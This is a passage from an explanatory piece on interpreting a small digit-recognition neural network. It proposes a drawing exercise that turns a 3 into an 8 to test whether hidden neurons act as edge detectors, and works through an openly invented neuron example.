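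A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign viewers to watch the first video alone, both videos, or a version of the first with the correction inserted after the story. A week later, they could ask viewers what a first-layer neuron in the trained network responds to and whether scrambling the pixels of every image would hurt the network's performance.

### Drawing a 3 and turning it into an 8

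Until someone runs that test, learners can at least check the story on the network itself with Sanderson's exercise of slowly extending a 3 into an 8. In the written lesson's drawing tool, they can click on a first-layer neuron to see its weight image. As they draw, the new ink uncovers the weights beneath it, so they can see which ones are raising or lowering the neuron's activation.

The exercise becomes a sharper test if the learner writes down a prediction first and adds two drawings that Sanderson does not mention.

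| Drawing | If each neuron detects one small edge | If each neuron compares a broad template |
|---|---|---|
| The stroke that closes the top of the 3 | Only the few neurons for edges in that spot change | Many neurons may change, some up and some down |
| The same stroke alone on an empty grid | The same few neurons are active | The result can differ, because the rest of the digit is missing |
| A solid patch of ink over the same spot | Those neurons stay off | Ink on positive weights still raises the sum |

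An invented neuron shows why the second drawing is useful. Suppose its bias is −13, the ink of the 3 adds 8, and the closing stroke adds 10. The sum is −5 for the 3 and 5 for the finished shape, so the activation rises from about 0.01 to about 0.99, and the neuron looks like a detector of that stroke. But with the stroke alone, the sum is −3 and the activation is only about 0.05. A true edge neuron would respond equally to the stroke alone and to the finished shape, because its weights outside its small patch are zero.

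A similar check is useful for the second hidden layer because its neurons have no weight images. Closing only the upper gap of a 3 produces something like a 9. A neuron that detects upper loops should switch on when that gap closes and stay on when the lower gap closes too, making an 8. It should also be on for an ordinary 9 and off for a 1. If none of the layer's 16 neurons behaves this way, that would be evidence against a single loop neuron, but the layer could still represent the loop as a direction over several neurons.

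The drawing program in the first lesson centres and resizes each drawing before passing it to the network. If the live tool does the same, ink added on the left may shift the rest of the digit to the right, and that shift alone could change the neurons' activations and spoil the comparison. A 3 whose tips already reach as far left as the finished 8 will largely avoid the problem.
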